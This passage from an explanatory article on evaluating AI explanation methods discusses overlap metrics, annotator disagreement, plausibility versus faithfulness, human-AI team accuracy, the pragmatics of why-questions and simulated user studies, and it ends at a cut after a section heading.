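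### Overlap with what people mark

For images, the most common measure is the intersection over union (IoU) of *H*, the set of pixels that people marked, and *M*, the set that the explanation highlights.

*IoU = (pixels in both H and M) / (pixels in H or M or both)*

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose people mark 40 pixels of a husky. A faithful heatmap of the husky classifier highlights 50 pixels, mostly snow, and shares only 10 with the human marks. An unfaithful heatmap also highlights 50 pixels but shares 30 with the human marks.

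| | Faithful heatmap (mostly snow) | Unfaithful heatmap (mostly dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in both sets | 10 | 30 |
| Pixels in either set | 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 | 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 |
| IoU | 10/80 = 0.125 | 30/60 = 0.5 |
| Precision (share of highlighted pixels that people marked) | 10/50 = 0.2 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Recall (share of marked pixels that the heatmap highlights) | 10/40 = 0.25 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

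The unfaithful heatmap scores better in every row. Some researchers count an explanation as a match only if its IoU is at least 0.5, and only the unfaithful heatmap meets that threshold.

The scores also depend on how the reference was made. According to DFKI's catalogue, researchers often reuse annotations drawn for another purpose, such as boxes around objects. Suppose the reference is a box of 80 pixels containing the 40 husky pixels and 40 pixels of the surrounding scene. If 25 of the faithful heatmap's snowy pixels fall inside the box, its overlap rises to 35 and its IoU to 35/95, or 0.37. If 10 more of the unfaithful heatmap's pixels fall inside the box, its overlap rises to 40 and its IoU becomes 40/90, or 0.44. The gap between the two scores has nearly closed, although neither heatmap has changed.

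The pointing game is simpler. The researcher checks whether the pixel with the highest score lies inside the marked region, and reports how often this happens over many pictures. This avoids deciding how many pixels count as highlighted, but it ignores every other pixel. If the highest-scoring pixel in the snowy heatmap were one of the 10 on the dog, the heatmap would pass.

Comparing the whole ranking of pixels or words uses more of the information. Researchers may record where people look when they do a task, then calculate the rank correlation between this human attention map and the explanation's scores. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. With *n* regions and no ties, Spearman's version is

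*ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *d* is the difference between a region's two ranks. Suppose people rank five regions of a picture and an explanation swaps their top two. Two regions then differ by one rank each, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. An explanation that swapped the bottom two would also score 0.9, even though most readers would care much more about which region came first. Nauta and colleagues note that critics have found limitations in Spearman's measure for global rankings, and that Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, can mislead at the tail end of a distribution. Human attention is also an imperfect record of human reasons. A person may look at a dog's collar without treating it as evidence of the breed.

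Researchers often score text explanations with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "the animal has a long muzzle". The explanation "the animal has a short muzzle" shares five of its six words with the reference but means the opposite. "Its snout is elongated" means nearly the same as the reference but shares no words with it. Nauta and colleagues add that these scores correlate with people's judgments of fluency, so a high score may partly reflect good writing.

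Whether these formulas measure agreement with prior knowledge depends on where the reference comes from. According to DFKI's catalogue, the same comparison tests plausibility when the reference comes from people, and faithfulness when it comes from artificial data with a single known rule, like the flower pictures that differ only in colour. A reported IoU of 0.5 therefore means little unless we know who or what supplied the reference.

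### When people give different reasons

People who give the same answer may have different reasons for it, and a single reference conceals this. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of social media posts in which annotators labelled offensive language or hate speech and marked the words that supported their decision. The English collection contains 20,000 posts with three annotators each, and the Portuguese one contains 7,000 comments about Brazilian politicians, annotated by two experts.

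The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 for English and 0.67 for Portuguese. An explanation that scores 0.35 on the English posts therefore matches a person about as well as another person does. The average human annotator of those posts would also fall below the common cut-off of 0.5. The Portuguese annotators may have agreed more because they were experts, but they also had an easier task, choosing between two labels instead of three.

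To get a single reference, researchers must combine the annotators' marks. They can keep the words that a majority marked, keep every word that anyone marked (the union), or give each word a graded score equal to the share of annotators who marked it. Muscato and colleagues print a hostile English post about immigration that shows how much this choice matters. The three annotators marked six, eight and five words. One model's explanation had six words, and the explanation from another model, trained on graded marks, had nine. The IoU scores below follow from the word lists in their paper.

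| Reference | Words in reference | Six-word explanation | Nine-word explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Annotator 2 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Majority | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Union | 9 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The six-word explanation scores perfectly against the majority reference, and the nine-word explanation scores perfectly against the union. Annotator 2, whose marks favour the longer explanation, labelled the post offensive, as did the model that gave that explanation. The other two annotators labelled it hate speech. The apparent disagreement about reasons is therefore partly a disagreement about which label is correct.

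Each way of combining the annotators' marks has a drawback. A majority vote discards reasons that only one person saw, and Muscato and colleagues warn that this may silence members of the groups that hate speech targets, who are often best placed to recognise its subtler forms. The union keeps those reasons, but it also keeps every careless mark and favours long explanations. Graded scores preserve the most information, though with two annotators a word can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. No formula can separate a legitimate minority view from a mistake, so the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Reasons that most people recognise may be enough for a moderator who must publicly justify removing a post, while a moderator looking for overlooked harms would want the union.

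The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of reference. Muscato and colleagues trained several versions of the same classifier and scored the words each version gave most attention. On the English posts, the version trained on majority marks scored 0.141 on a measure based on IoU, and the version trained on the union scored 0.495. But on a measure that rewards ranking marked words above unmarked ones, regardless of the cut-off, the majority version scored 0.745 and the union version 0.239. Which version appears more plausible therefore depends on the measure reported.

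Another result from Muscato and colleagues suggests that human marks are less informative when people disagree about them. They trained a different type of classifier on either the majority's words or randomly sampled words. On the Portuguese comments, the majority's words gave a much better IoU-based score (0.716 against 0.373). On the English posts, where annotators agreed less, the random words did slightly better (0.557 against 0.539). Each version was trained with a single random seed, so the small English difference may be chance, but even a tie would mean that the human marks helped no more than random words.

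Judgments of plausibility also vary with expertise. In the medical case that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe, the doctor can check claims that the lay reader has to take on trust. Averaging their scores would produce a number that represents neither reader's judgment. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend collecting and assessing plausibility judgments according to the annotators' expertise. A low score from an explanation's intended readers, whether patients or doctors, is a problem even if the other group approves of the explanation.

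Experts' marks can also omit good reasons for an answer. DFKI's catalogue cites cases in which models found valid reasons that the human annotators had not given. A low agreement score therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation method or the model is at fault.

### Agreement among explanation methods

When no human reference exists, some researchers compare explanation methods with one another, either by treating an established method as the standard or by calculating how similar several methods' scores are. Nauta and colleagues list this as a way to measure agreement with prior knowledge, but warn that it does not test faithfulness. It also seems a poor test of agreement with prior knowledge, since the comparison does not use anyone's beliefs. For example, two methods could agree by both highlighting the snow in the husky picture, even though that result would surprise people.

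In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify recordings of welding, machine vibrations and heartbeats. Citing the Co-12 list, they assessed coherence by the cosine similarity between the scores of several explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The researchers acknowledge that methods may disagree because they capture different aspects of a model, but suggest that high agreement is a sign that the highlighted features influence the model.

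Hahn and colleagues' own deletion tests give reason to doubt this. For each method, they deleted the features it ranked highest and measured how much more the model's performance dropped than when they deleted features at random. A result of zero means the method did no better than chance.

| Data and model | Agreement among methods | Advantage over random deletion, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|
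| Machine vibrations, linear model | 0.84 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Heartbeats, neural network on simplified data | 0.87 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Heartbeats, neural network on raw data | 0.71 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Welding, linear model | 0.69 | 0.02 to 0.25 |

In these four cases, the methods agreed more where their rankings were less informative. Another heartbeat model did not fit this pattern, with agreement of 0.90 and an advantage of 0.17 for the best method. But the vibration result shows that methods can agree closely without identifying anything the model relies on.

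That result may have occurred because the linear model always chose the same class. About 96% of the vibration recordings belonged to one class, and the model's average performance score under random deletion was 0.49, which is what a model would get by always choosing that class. If the model did so, the methods agreed even though there were no important features to find.

Several things can produce such agreement. RISE, another of the methods tested, hides parts of the input as LIME does, so a misleading replacement for the hidden parts could affect both methods in the same way. Cosine similarity also tends to be high for scores that are never negative. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, so 0.84 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Hahn and colleagues compared their deletion results with a random baseline, but not their agreement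 results.

Hahn and colleagues also propose comparing explanations with the training data. Their measure takes the stretch of a recording that an explanation ranks highest, finds training examples with the same pattern in the same position, and calculates how many belong to the same class. A high score shows that the pattern is typical of the class. They hope this will help distinguish genuine patterns from accidental ones, but an accidental pattern can be just as typical. For example, snow would have received a perfect score on a similar measure applied to the husky classifier's training pictures.

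## Whether a believable explanation is a better one

All the usual measures of agreement with prior knowledge reward an explanation for resembling one a person would give. Researchers disagree about whether this resemblance makes an explanation better. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property of an explanation and a necessary condition for every purpose. Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods.

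That would be a large change, since no other Co-12 property was as common in the quantitative evaluations that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Jin and colleagues' revised paper gives the count as 62 of the 181 (34%) instead of 68.

Jin and colleagues object to choosing explanation methods by their plausibility, meaning their similarity to human explanations, and to tuning a method to increase it. They accept measuring plausibility as a step towards something else, such as finding out whether explanations help people catch errors. Their revised paper lists eight reasons for using plausibility as a criterion, but two extend others on the list, which leaves six to examine.

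### How people judge one another's explanations

When a colleague explains a decision, we ask whether the explanation sounds right. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for grading explanations, cites Miller's point that the listener should judge a good explanation to be true or likely true. It seems natural to judge AI explanations the same way, and to treat what a human expert would say as the correct answer.

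Jin and colleagues reply that this habit works between people because we assume that a colleague's explanation is connected to the actual reasons for the decision, and that good reasons tend to go with good decisions. Neither can be assumed of an explanation method until someone has tested it. An AI explanation is correct if it matches what happens inside the model, and human reasoning about the same picture is a separate process. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that prior knowledge is independent of the model, so metrics that rely on it give no useful information about the model's inner mechanism. Jin and colleagues add that explanations should check the model as peer reviewers check a paper, and that rewarding explanations for plausibility is like giving reviewers an incentive to approve.

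The best reply is that human explanations often violate these assumptions too, and we manage with them. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) observe in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people commonly accept one another's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. But people have a lifetime of experience with human reasons, which helps them notice when a colleague's explanation is odd. Few people have comparable experience with the reasons behind a neural network's output, so accepting explanations without a guarantee works poorly for AI models.

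### What plausibility reveals about the model

Jin and colleagues question a second reason for favoring plausible explanations, that they make a system more transparent. They equate transparency with faithfulness and use a causal diagram to argue that plausibility cannot measure it. The plausibility score depends on the explanation and the human reference, while the faithfulness score depends on the explanation and the model. They conclude that the two scores are independent given the explanation.

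This conclusion requires that nothing else connects the human reference to the model, which is too strong. People label the training data, and Jin and colleagues themselves describe the model's predictions as grounded in that data and in human knowledge. They add, correctly, that a model never captures either completely, but even a partial connection makes plausibility some evidence of faithfulness. If a model learned from radiologists' labels and works well at several hospitals, a heatmap centred on the tumour is more likely to be faithful than one centred on a corner of the scan. This evidence is weakest when the model has learned a shortcut that its labellers never considered, which is also when explanations matter most.

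Some also argue that plausible explanations show that the model has learned the features people use. Jin and colleagues partly agree, but they credit the model's training, not the explanation method. Developers can train a model to rely on features that experts consider important, but choosing a method that gives more plausible explanations does not change the model.

If the developer of the husky classifier retrains it on pictures with snow behind both animals, and LIME's patches move from the snow to the animals, only the model has changed, so the rise in plausibility is evidence about the model. If the developer instead keeps the old classifier and replaces LIME with a method that traces outlines, the explanation will show a dog and its plausibility score will rise, but the classifier will still rely on snow. Plausibility can therefore help to compare models when a tested explanation method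 stays fixed, but it is a poor way to compare explanation methods for a single model.

### Whether people need plausible explanations to understand

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility is important to how people make sense of things. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists plausibility as a desirable quality, on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

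Jin and colleagues agree that familiar features make an explanation easier to follow but deny that they are necessary. Their example is a model that tells bees from flies. If the explanation highlights an area that people would not use, they may be unable to tell what the model has picked out. They can easily follow an explanation that highlights features they would use themselves, but they can also follow one that highlights unexpected features and describes them in words. Jin and colleagues add that a moderate gain in plausibility, such as from 0.1 to 0.4, may not help at all, since the reader may still be unsure what the explanation means.

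The husky experiment supports the view that an explanation has to be plausible to be understood, since almost all the students could name snow or the background after seeing LIME's patches. They had to recognise the snow to do this, even if they hadn't expected it. Plausibility may well be a prerequisite for understanding if "plausible" only means "recognisable", but the overlap scores don't measure whether an explanation is recognisable.

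An explanation that is easy to follow can also mislead people. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that users may infer incorrect information that an explanation does not state.

### Whether plausible explanations build trust

The argument from trust is that a plausible explanation makes people more willing to accept a prediction, and that accepting many predictions adds up to trust in the system.

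For the first step, Jin and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded the tumours in 25 brain scans as high or low. For each scan, the doctor gave an initial judgment, saw the model's answer with a heatmap, and made a final decision. The doctor also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. After adjusting for scan difficulty, Jin and colleagues estimated that doctors would agree with the model 94% of the time when they rated the heatmap above 5, and 77% of the time otherwise.

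Jin and colleagues interpret the difference of 17 percentage points as an effect of plausibility, but the doctors' initial opinions could account for much of it. A doctor who already thinks a tumour is high-grade will probably agree with a model that gives the same answer and approve of its heatmap. They acknowledge that agreement is an imperfect sign that a doctor accepted the model's advice. A better test would use only the scans on which the doctor and the model initially disagreed, and measure whether doctors changed their minds more often when the heatmap was plausible.

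They object mainly to the second step. Drawing on theories of trust between people, they argue that lasting trust depends partly on predictability. A doctor needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, so a good explanation should sometimes lower the doctor's confidence in a prediction. Convincing explanations of wrong answers raise it instead, and users who discover this may stop trusting the system altogether. This seems likely, but the paper doesn't test it in any of its data analyses.

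### Misleading explanations

The last of the six reasons is that a plausible explanation signals a correct prediction, which would help people decide when to follow the model if the signal were reliable. Jin and colleagues reply that methods chosen for plausibility will tend to make wrong predictions look good too. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation, whereas an implausible one is a useful warning. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) describe a related "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of incorrect advice may lead people to trust it.

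Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that is right 90% of the time. If choosing the most plausible explanation method makes doctors accept 5% more of the model's answers, they would accept 50 more answers over 1,000 scans, and five of those would be wrong.

The example leaves out the other 45 scans, which the model would get right. Whether the change is harmful depends on how many scans the doctors would have got right without it. Doctors who are right 80% of the time would have got about 40 of the 50 right by themselves, so accepting the model's answers gives them five more correct decisions. But doctors who are right 96% of the time would have got 48 right, so they lose three.

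The example also assumes that plausibility is unrelated to correctness. Jin and colleagues infer this from the definition of plausibility, which doesn't include whether the prediction is right. But two things can be related in practice even if neither is part of the other's definition. A model that relies on the wrong part of a scan may well make more mistakes, in which case faithful heatmaps would be less plausible when the prediction is wrong. Researchers have to measure whether plausibility and correctness are related for each model and method.

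Jin and colleagues looked for misleading explanations in real data. They applied 16 explanation methods to five neural networks that graded brain tumours with an average accuracy of 89% and differed only in their random starting values. With 74 test scans, this gave 370 explanations per method. They measured plausibility as the share of highlighted features that fell inside the tumour outline drawn by people. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the network's probability for the correct grade by more than 0.75. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to give a larger share of misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 16 methods.

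This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because plausibility is part of the definition of a misleading explanation. Suppose a network gives the correct grade a probability of only 0.1. A heatmap with a plausibility of 0.9 is then misleading, but one with a plausibility of 0.8 is not, since the difference between plausibility and probability is only 0.7. The network's probability is the same whichever method explains it, so a method whose heatmaps are more plausible on every scan can never have fewer misleading ones. The result shows that some methods give plausible explanations even when the network is wrong, but not that doctors would make more mistakes with those methods. That also depends on how plausible the explanations are when the network is right.

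### When a person and a model do better together

People and models make different mistakes, so together they could in principle be more accurate than either alone. Jin and colleagues give two theorems about when this can happen. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *m* the model's and *t* the team's. In each case, the person either accepts the model's answer or uses their own, and how likely they are to accept it depends on how plausible the explanation is.

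The first theorem states that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the team cannot be more accurate than its better member. If the person accepts a share *b* of the model's answers, then

*t = b·m + (1 − b)·h*

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time and the acceptance rate is 70%, the team is right 87% of the time.

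The second theorem gives the conditions for doing better. It assumes that greater plausibility never makes people less likely to accept an answer. Let *R* be the share of the model's right answers that the person accepts and *W* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The set-up gives

*t = h + m(1 − h)·R − h(1 − m)·W*

The second term is what the team gains when the model corrects the person, and the third is what it loses when the model misleads a person who would have been right. If the person is at least as accurate as the model, the team beats both when

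*R > W·h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h))*

If the model is more accurate, the requirement is stricter:

*R > [W·h(1 − m) + (m − h)] / (m(1 − h))*

For the doctor and model above, this becomes *R* > 0.44*W* + 0.56.

| Right answers accepted (*R*) | Wrong answers accepted (*W*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 87.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 50% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 93.1% |

Only the last team beats the model. In the third row, the doctor accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but rejects too many right answers for the team to beat the model. The first two rows show that making every explanation more convincing can improve the team's accuracy if the model is more accurate than the doctor. Jin and colleagues count this as no benefit, because the hospital could get the same accuracy from the model alone. But where the law or professional practice requires a doctor to decide,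 a gain of three percentage points is worth having. If the doctor's and the model's accuracies were swapped, making every explanation more convincing would lower the team's accuracy from 83% to 80%.

Both theorems also assume, but only in the proof, that the person is right with probability *h* whenever they reject the model's answer. Doctors may be better at some cases than others. Suppose half the scans are easy, and a doctor gets all of those right and 60% of the hard ones, so *h* is 80%. The model is right on 90% of both kinds. If the heatmaps look convincing on the hard scans and odd on the easy ones, the doctor follows the model only on the hard ones. The team then gets 100% of the easy scans and 90% of the hard ones right, or 95% overall. This is better than either the doctor or the model alone, even though plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. The first theorem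 is therefore guaranteed to hold only if people are no more accurate than usual when they reject the model's advice.

Jin and colleagues also simulated teams working on 2,000 cases each. When they made plausibility unrelated to correctness, no team outperformed its better member. The simulation used the theorems' assumptions, so it checks their algebra but doesn't show how real doctors behave.

### What changes when explanations are unfaithful

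Jin and colleagues give an example of choosing among explanation methods that perform similarly on other criteria. They also say that researchers should test faithfulness first. If several methods pass, choosing between them by plausibility might seem harmless.

Choosing the more plausible of two equally faithful explanations can do harm, because a faithful explanation can be incomplete. Suppose an image classifier relies on both the snow and the animal's muzzle. One explanation lists only the snow, another lists only the muzzle, and both do equally well on a deletion test. Choosing the muzzle because it is more plausible would hide the classifier's faulty reliance on the snow. But if both explanations list the same causes, choosing the one that is easier to read does little harm.

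The supposition does not hold in the comparison of 16 methods, because the methods differed in faithfulness. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that among five methods with similar and relatively high faithfulness scores, between 0.48 and 0.53, the more plausible ones still tended to give more misleading explanations. They also say that five methods are too few for a statistical test. The definition of "misleading" makes such a tendency likely anyway.

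*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about the model's reasons. At worst, someone could design explanations to hide unfair decisions. Unfaithfulness also makes an implausible explanation less useful as a warning about the model, because the fault may lie in the explanation method instead. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) raises this possibility too.

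However, an unfaithful explanation can still meet the conditions of the second theorem. In the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, where false highlights reveal only whether the model is right, people could accept nearly all its right answers and reject nearly all its wrong ones. High accuracy by the person and model together is therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful. The highlights work as a confidence score, and an actual score would help users just as much without misinforming them about the model's reasons. Such a score would be enough for a doctor deciding whether to ask for a second opinion, but an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the real reasons.

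### Agreement with what the model does

Faithfulness is difficult to use as the first test because nobody can fully establish it for a large neural network. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define a successful explanation instead as one that gives the reader a coherent mental model of the AI system, meaning a model that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict. Faithfulness is useful for this but not necessary. The explanation is correct enough if a sufficient search finds no contradiction. Otherwise, the reader revises their understanding and tests it again.

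Jacovi and colleagues use "coherence" for a property that depends on what the model does next, while Nauta and colleagues use the same word for agreement with prior knowledge, meaning what the reader already believed.

An explanation can be believable without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that classifies a cat as a carnivore, with the explanation that it detected whiskers. This agrees with what people know about cats, but the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. It would then behave the same way on pictures with grass and no whiskers, and testing it on such pictures would contradict the explanation. For the husky classifier, the unexpected explanation holds up better, because reliance on snow accounts for its two mistakes and reliance on muzzles does not.

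According to this argument, human judgment is useful because someone who has looked for exceptions to an explanation and found none has learned something about the model. But the argument doesn't support scoring explanations by their overlap with human annotations, because measuring that overlap involves no new observation of the model's behaviour.

Coherence with behaviour is much closer to faithfulness as researchers test it. In a deletion test, for example, researchers derive a prediction from the explanation and check it against the model's output. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that existing measures of explanation quality capture coherence. The main difference is that they care about what the reader concludes, and a faithful explanation can leave a reader with a false idea of how the model will behave. In their example, a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as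 positive, and the explanation marks "Mexican". The word may really have mattered, but the reader could think that the classifier responds to the country or to the type of food. Trying the same sentence with "Indian" and with "fish" would help to settle this.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on which cases people check. For example, the explanations "it relies on the muzzle" and "it relies on snow" fit the husky classifier's training pictures equally well. People can tell them apart only with a picture such as one of a husky in snow. Jacovi and colleagues do not specify how much searching is enough, which they regard as a question for society or regulators. Prior beliefs also affect the search. People fill the gaps in an explanation by imagining how they would have reasoned themselves, and a reader who already finds the explanation convincing has less reason to look for exceptions.

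Even a thorough search of a model's outputs may not reveal how the model produced them, since a surrogate model can give the same answers by a different computation. This matters little to someone who only needs to predict when the model will fail, but a developer who wants to repair the network needs to know how it computes its answers.

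## Relevance to the user and how it is measured

An explanation's relevance to the user depends on the question and the reader. A claim that an explanation is relevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both.

### What a why-question leaves unsaid

In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In his theory, such a question has three parts: the topic, which is the fact to be explained; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind; and the relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. People usually state only the topic and leave the rest to context.

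Van Fraassen's example, which he credits to Bengt Hansson, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "because he was hungry" works for some contrasts but not others.

| What the questioner wants to know | Does hunger answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve | Yes |
| Why Adam ate the apple rather than another fruit | No, because any fruit would have fed him |
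| Why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple | Only if the others were less hungry |

*Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives "foils", and describes explaining, very roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from among them.

Some contrasts leave a question without an answer. Paresis is a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers do not, his untreated syphilis is a good answer. But it does not explain why he has paresis when the other members of his country club, who all had untreated syphilis too, do not. The applicant with an income of £30,000 could be in a similar position. If the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000, the low income explains why it refused instead of approving. But if a neighbour on £30,000 got a loan, income does not explain why the neighbour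 succeeded and the applicant failed, even though the model used it.

Two people can also have the same contrast in mind but want different kinds of factor in the answer. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks why the porch light is on. If he wants to know whether guests are coming, "Because the switch is closed" is an impudent reply, but if he is rewiring the house and fears a short circuit, it is helpful. After a fatal car crash, a doctor may cite bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a mechanic the brakes and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen argues that these answers cannot simply be combined. The planner holds the faulty brakes fixed and imagines the road without shrubs, while the mechanic does the reverse. Anyone who writes a counterfactual explanation of a model's output must also choose what to hold fixed.

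Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. If any relation is allowed, an astrologer's answer counts as an explanation for anyone who asks an astrologer's question. Van Fraassen does say that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can make it relevant to an explanation. The natural counterpart for AI is that a factor must have influenced the model's output before it can be a relevant answer to a question about that output. Relevance is then a way to choose among faithful answers, and it doesn't have to be traded off against faithfulness.

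But relevance is not evidence of faithfulness. Van Fraassen points out that caring more about one kind of question is no reason to think a theory that answers it is true. Similarly, an applicant's wish to hear about income does not make it more likely that the model used income.

Hansson's definition of a good answer shows why relevance and faithfulness need separate checks. He proposed that an answer is good if, given that answer, the fact being explained is more probable than its alternatives are on average. Van Fraassen objects that "he took vitamin C" would then explain why someone recovered from a cold, since nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers, even if it has no effect. Suppose a bank's model refuses 95% of applicants, regardless of the day they apply. "You applied on a Tuesday" would pass Hansson's test, because refusal is far more probable than approval on a Tuesday. That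 answer addresses the right contrast, refusal rather than approval, but cites a factor that had no effect on the decision.

### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose work Miller's survey discusses, treated explanation as a form of conversation and applied to it the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed for cooperative speakers. The maxim of quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The maxim of relation is to keep to the point, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

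For an AI explanation, the maxim of quality corresponds roughly to faithfulness. The match is imperfect because a person who sincerely gives a mistaken explanation may still have respected the maxim. An explanation method has no beliefs, so we can only ask whether its output is accurate and whether anyone has tested it.

Citing oxygen to explain the Challenger explosion breaks the maxim of quantity, because listeners already take oxygen for granted. How much information is too much depends on the listener, so applying the maxim requires knowing something about that listener.

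### Question, task, expertise and situation

Nauta and colleagues include both the user's needs and expertise in a single property. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating how useful an explanation is for what the user has to do (relevance to the task) from whether it suits the circumstances of use (alignment with the situational context). Fit with the user's question is closest to their contrastivity, which they treat as a property of the explanation itself.

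The framework's example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Medical staff see the prediction and a chart of SHAP scores, then decide whether to discharge the patient. An explanation could fail to help them in several ways.

| Relevance to | How the explanation could fail the medical staff |
|---|---|
| The question | It shows why the risk is above average, when they asked why it has risen since yesterday |
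| The task | It lists only age and past admissions, which they cannot treat |
| The reader's expertise | It gives scores in units that only a statistician would understand |
| The situation | It needs ten minutes' study on a ward where they have one |

Improving one kind of relevance need not improve the others. A detailed chart may suit both the question and the task but still be useless in an emergency. Yet Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues include alignment with the situation among the properties researchers should measure for this system, but leave out relevance to the task. This is odd, because they want to predict whether staff will rely on the model, and their own framework links that kind of relevance to reliance.

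The framework has no separate property for expertise. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only a few, very general properties for personal characteristics in the literature and left them for later work. Yet what satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with another background, as Jonathon Phillips, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in a statement reported in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020). Some systems adapt their explanations to the reader for this reason.

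Researchers usually measure these kinds of relevance by asking people. Nauta and colleagues found only two measures that need no participants.

### The cost of acting on an explanation

The first measure, which Nauta and colleagues call pragmatism, applies to counterfactual explanations. The researcher uses knowledge of the field to give each feature a cost that reflects how hard it is for a person to change. The size of the change can also count, since raising your income by 5,000 is probably easier than raising it by 50,000. A simple version adds up the changes:

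*cost = sum over changed features of (cost per unit × size of change)*

Suppose each extra £1,000 of income costs 1 unit of effort. Nobody can become younger, so the cost of lowering one's age is infinite.

| Change that would win the loan | Features changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by £5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Income rises by £50,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Age falls by ten years | 1 | Infinite |

The number of changed features, a common measure of a counterfactual's compactness, is the same for all three explanations, but ranking them by cost gives the order that most applicants would choose.

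The measure is only as accurate as the researcher's guesses about how hard each change is. Earning an extra £5,000 may take a few more shifts for one applicant and a new career for another, so a formula that assigns everyone the same difficulty measures relevance to an average applicant. The formula also treats changes as independent, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with their current employer, which the model may count against them.

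The measure also doesn't suit every task. It is meant for readers who want a different decision, so it gives the worst possible score to the counterfactual about age, which an auditor looking for discrimination would value most. A low cost is also no evidence of faithfulness, because the researcher sets the costs without reference to the model. A low-cost change might not alter the decision at all, though this is easy to check by running the model on the changed application.

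### Simulated users

In a simulated user study, the researcher writes a rule for how a person would use an explanation and has a computer follow it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with two such designs.

One design tests whether explanations would help users decide which predictions to trust. The researcher labels some features untrustworthy, assuming that users would not want the model to rely on them. A simulated user removes these features from the explanation and checks whether the remaining scores imply a different prediction. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive, and LIME gives "moving" a score of +2, "Thursday" +3 and "slow" −4. The scores total +1, which implies a positive review. If "Thursday" is labelled untrustworthy, the simulated user removes it, gets a total of −2 and distrusts the prediction. The researcher can then delete "Thursday" from the review itself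 and run the classifier again. If the prediction becomes negative, the distrust was justified.

The other design tests whether explanations would help users choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues planted misleading features in the data and trained pairs of models with similar accuracy on validation data, the examples developers use to compare models. One model in each pair did worse on separate test data. The simulated user had to pick the better model by checking which one's explanations relied less on the planted features. Validation accuracy could not settle the choice, so any success had to come from the explanations.

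Unlike the cost measure, these studies provide some evidence about faithfulness. The researcher compares the simulated user's decisions with how the models behave, and explanations that name the wrong features usually lead to wrong decisions.

Tests with simulated users are less informative about real readers. A simulated user has exact information about which features are suspect and never misreads a score. Real people often lack that information, and in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, explanations did not help people who had not been warned of a planted signal. Simulated users that all follow the same rule also cannot differ in expertise or available time. A good result therefore shows that an explanation contains the information a task requires, but not that the people doing the task could find it.

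### What experts and end users say they need

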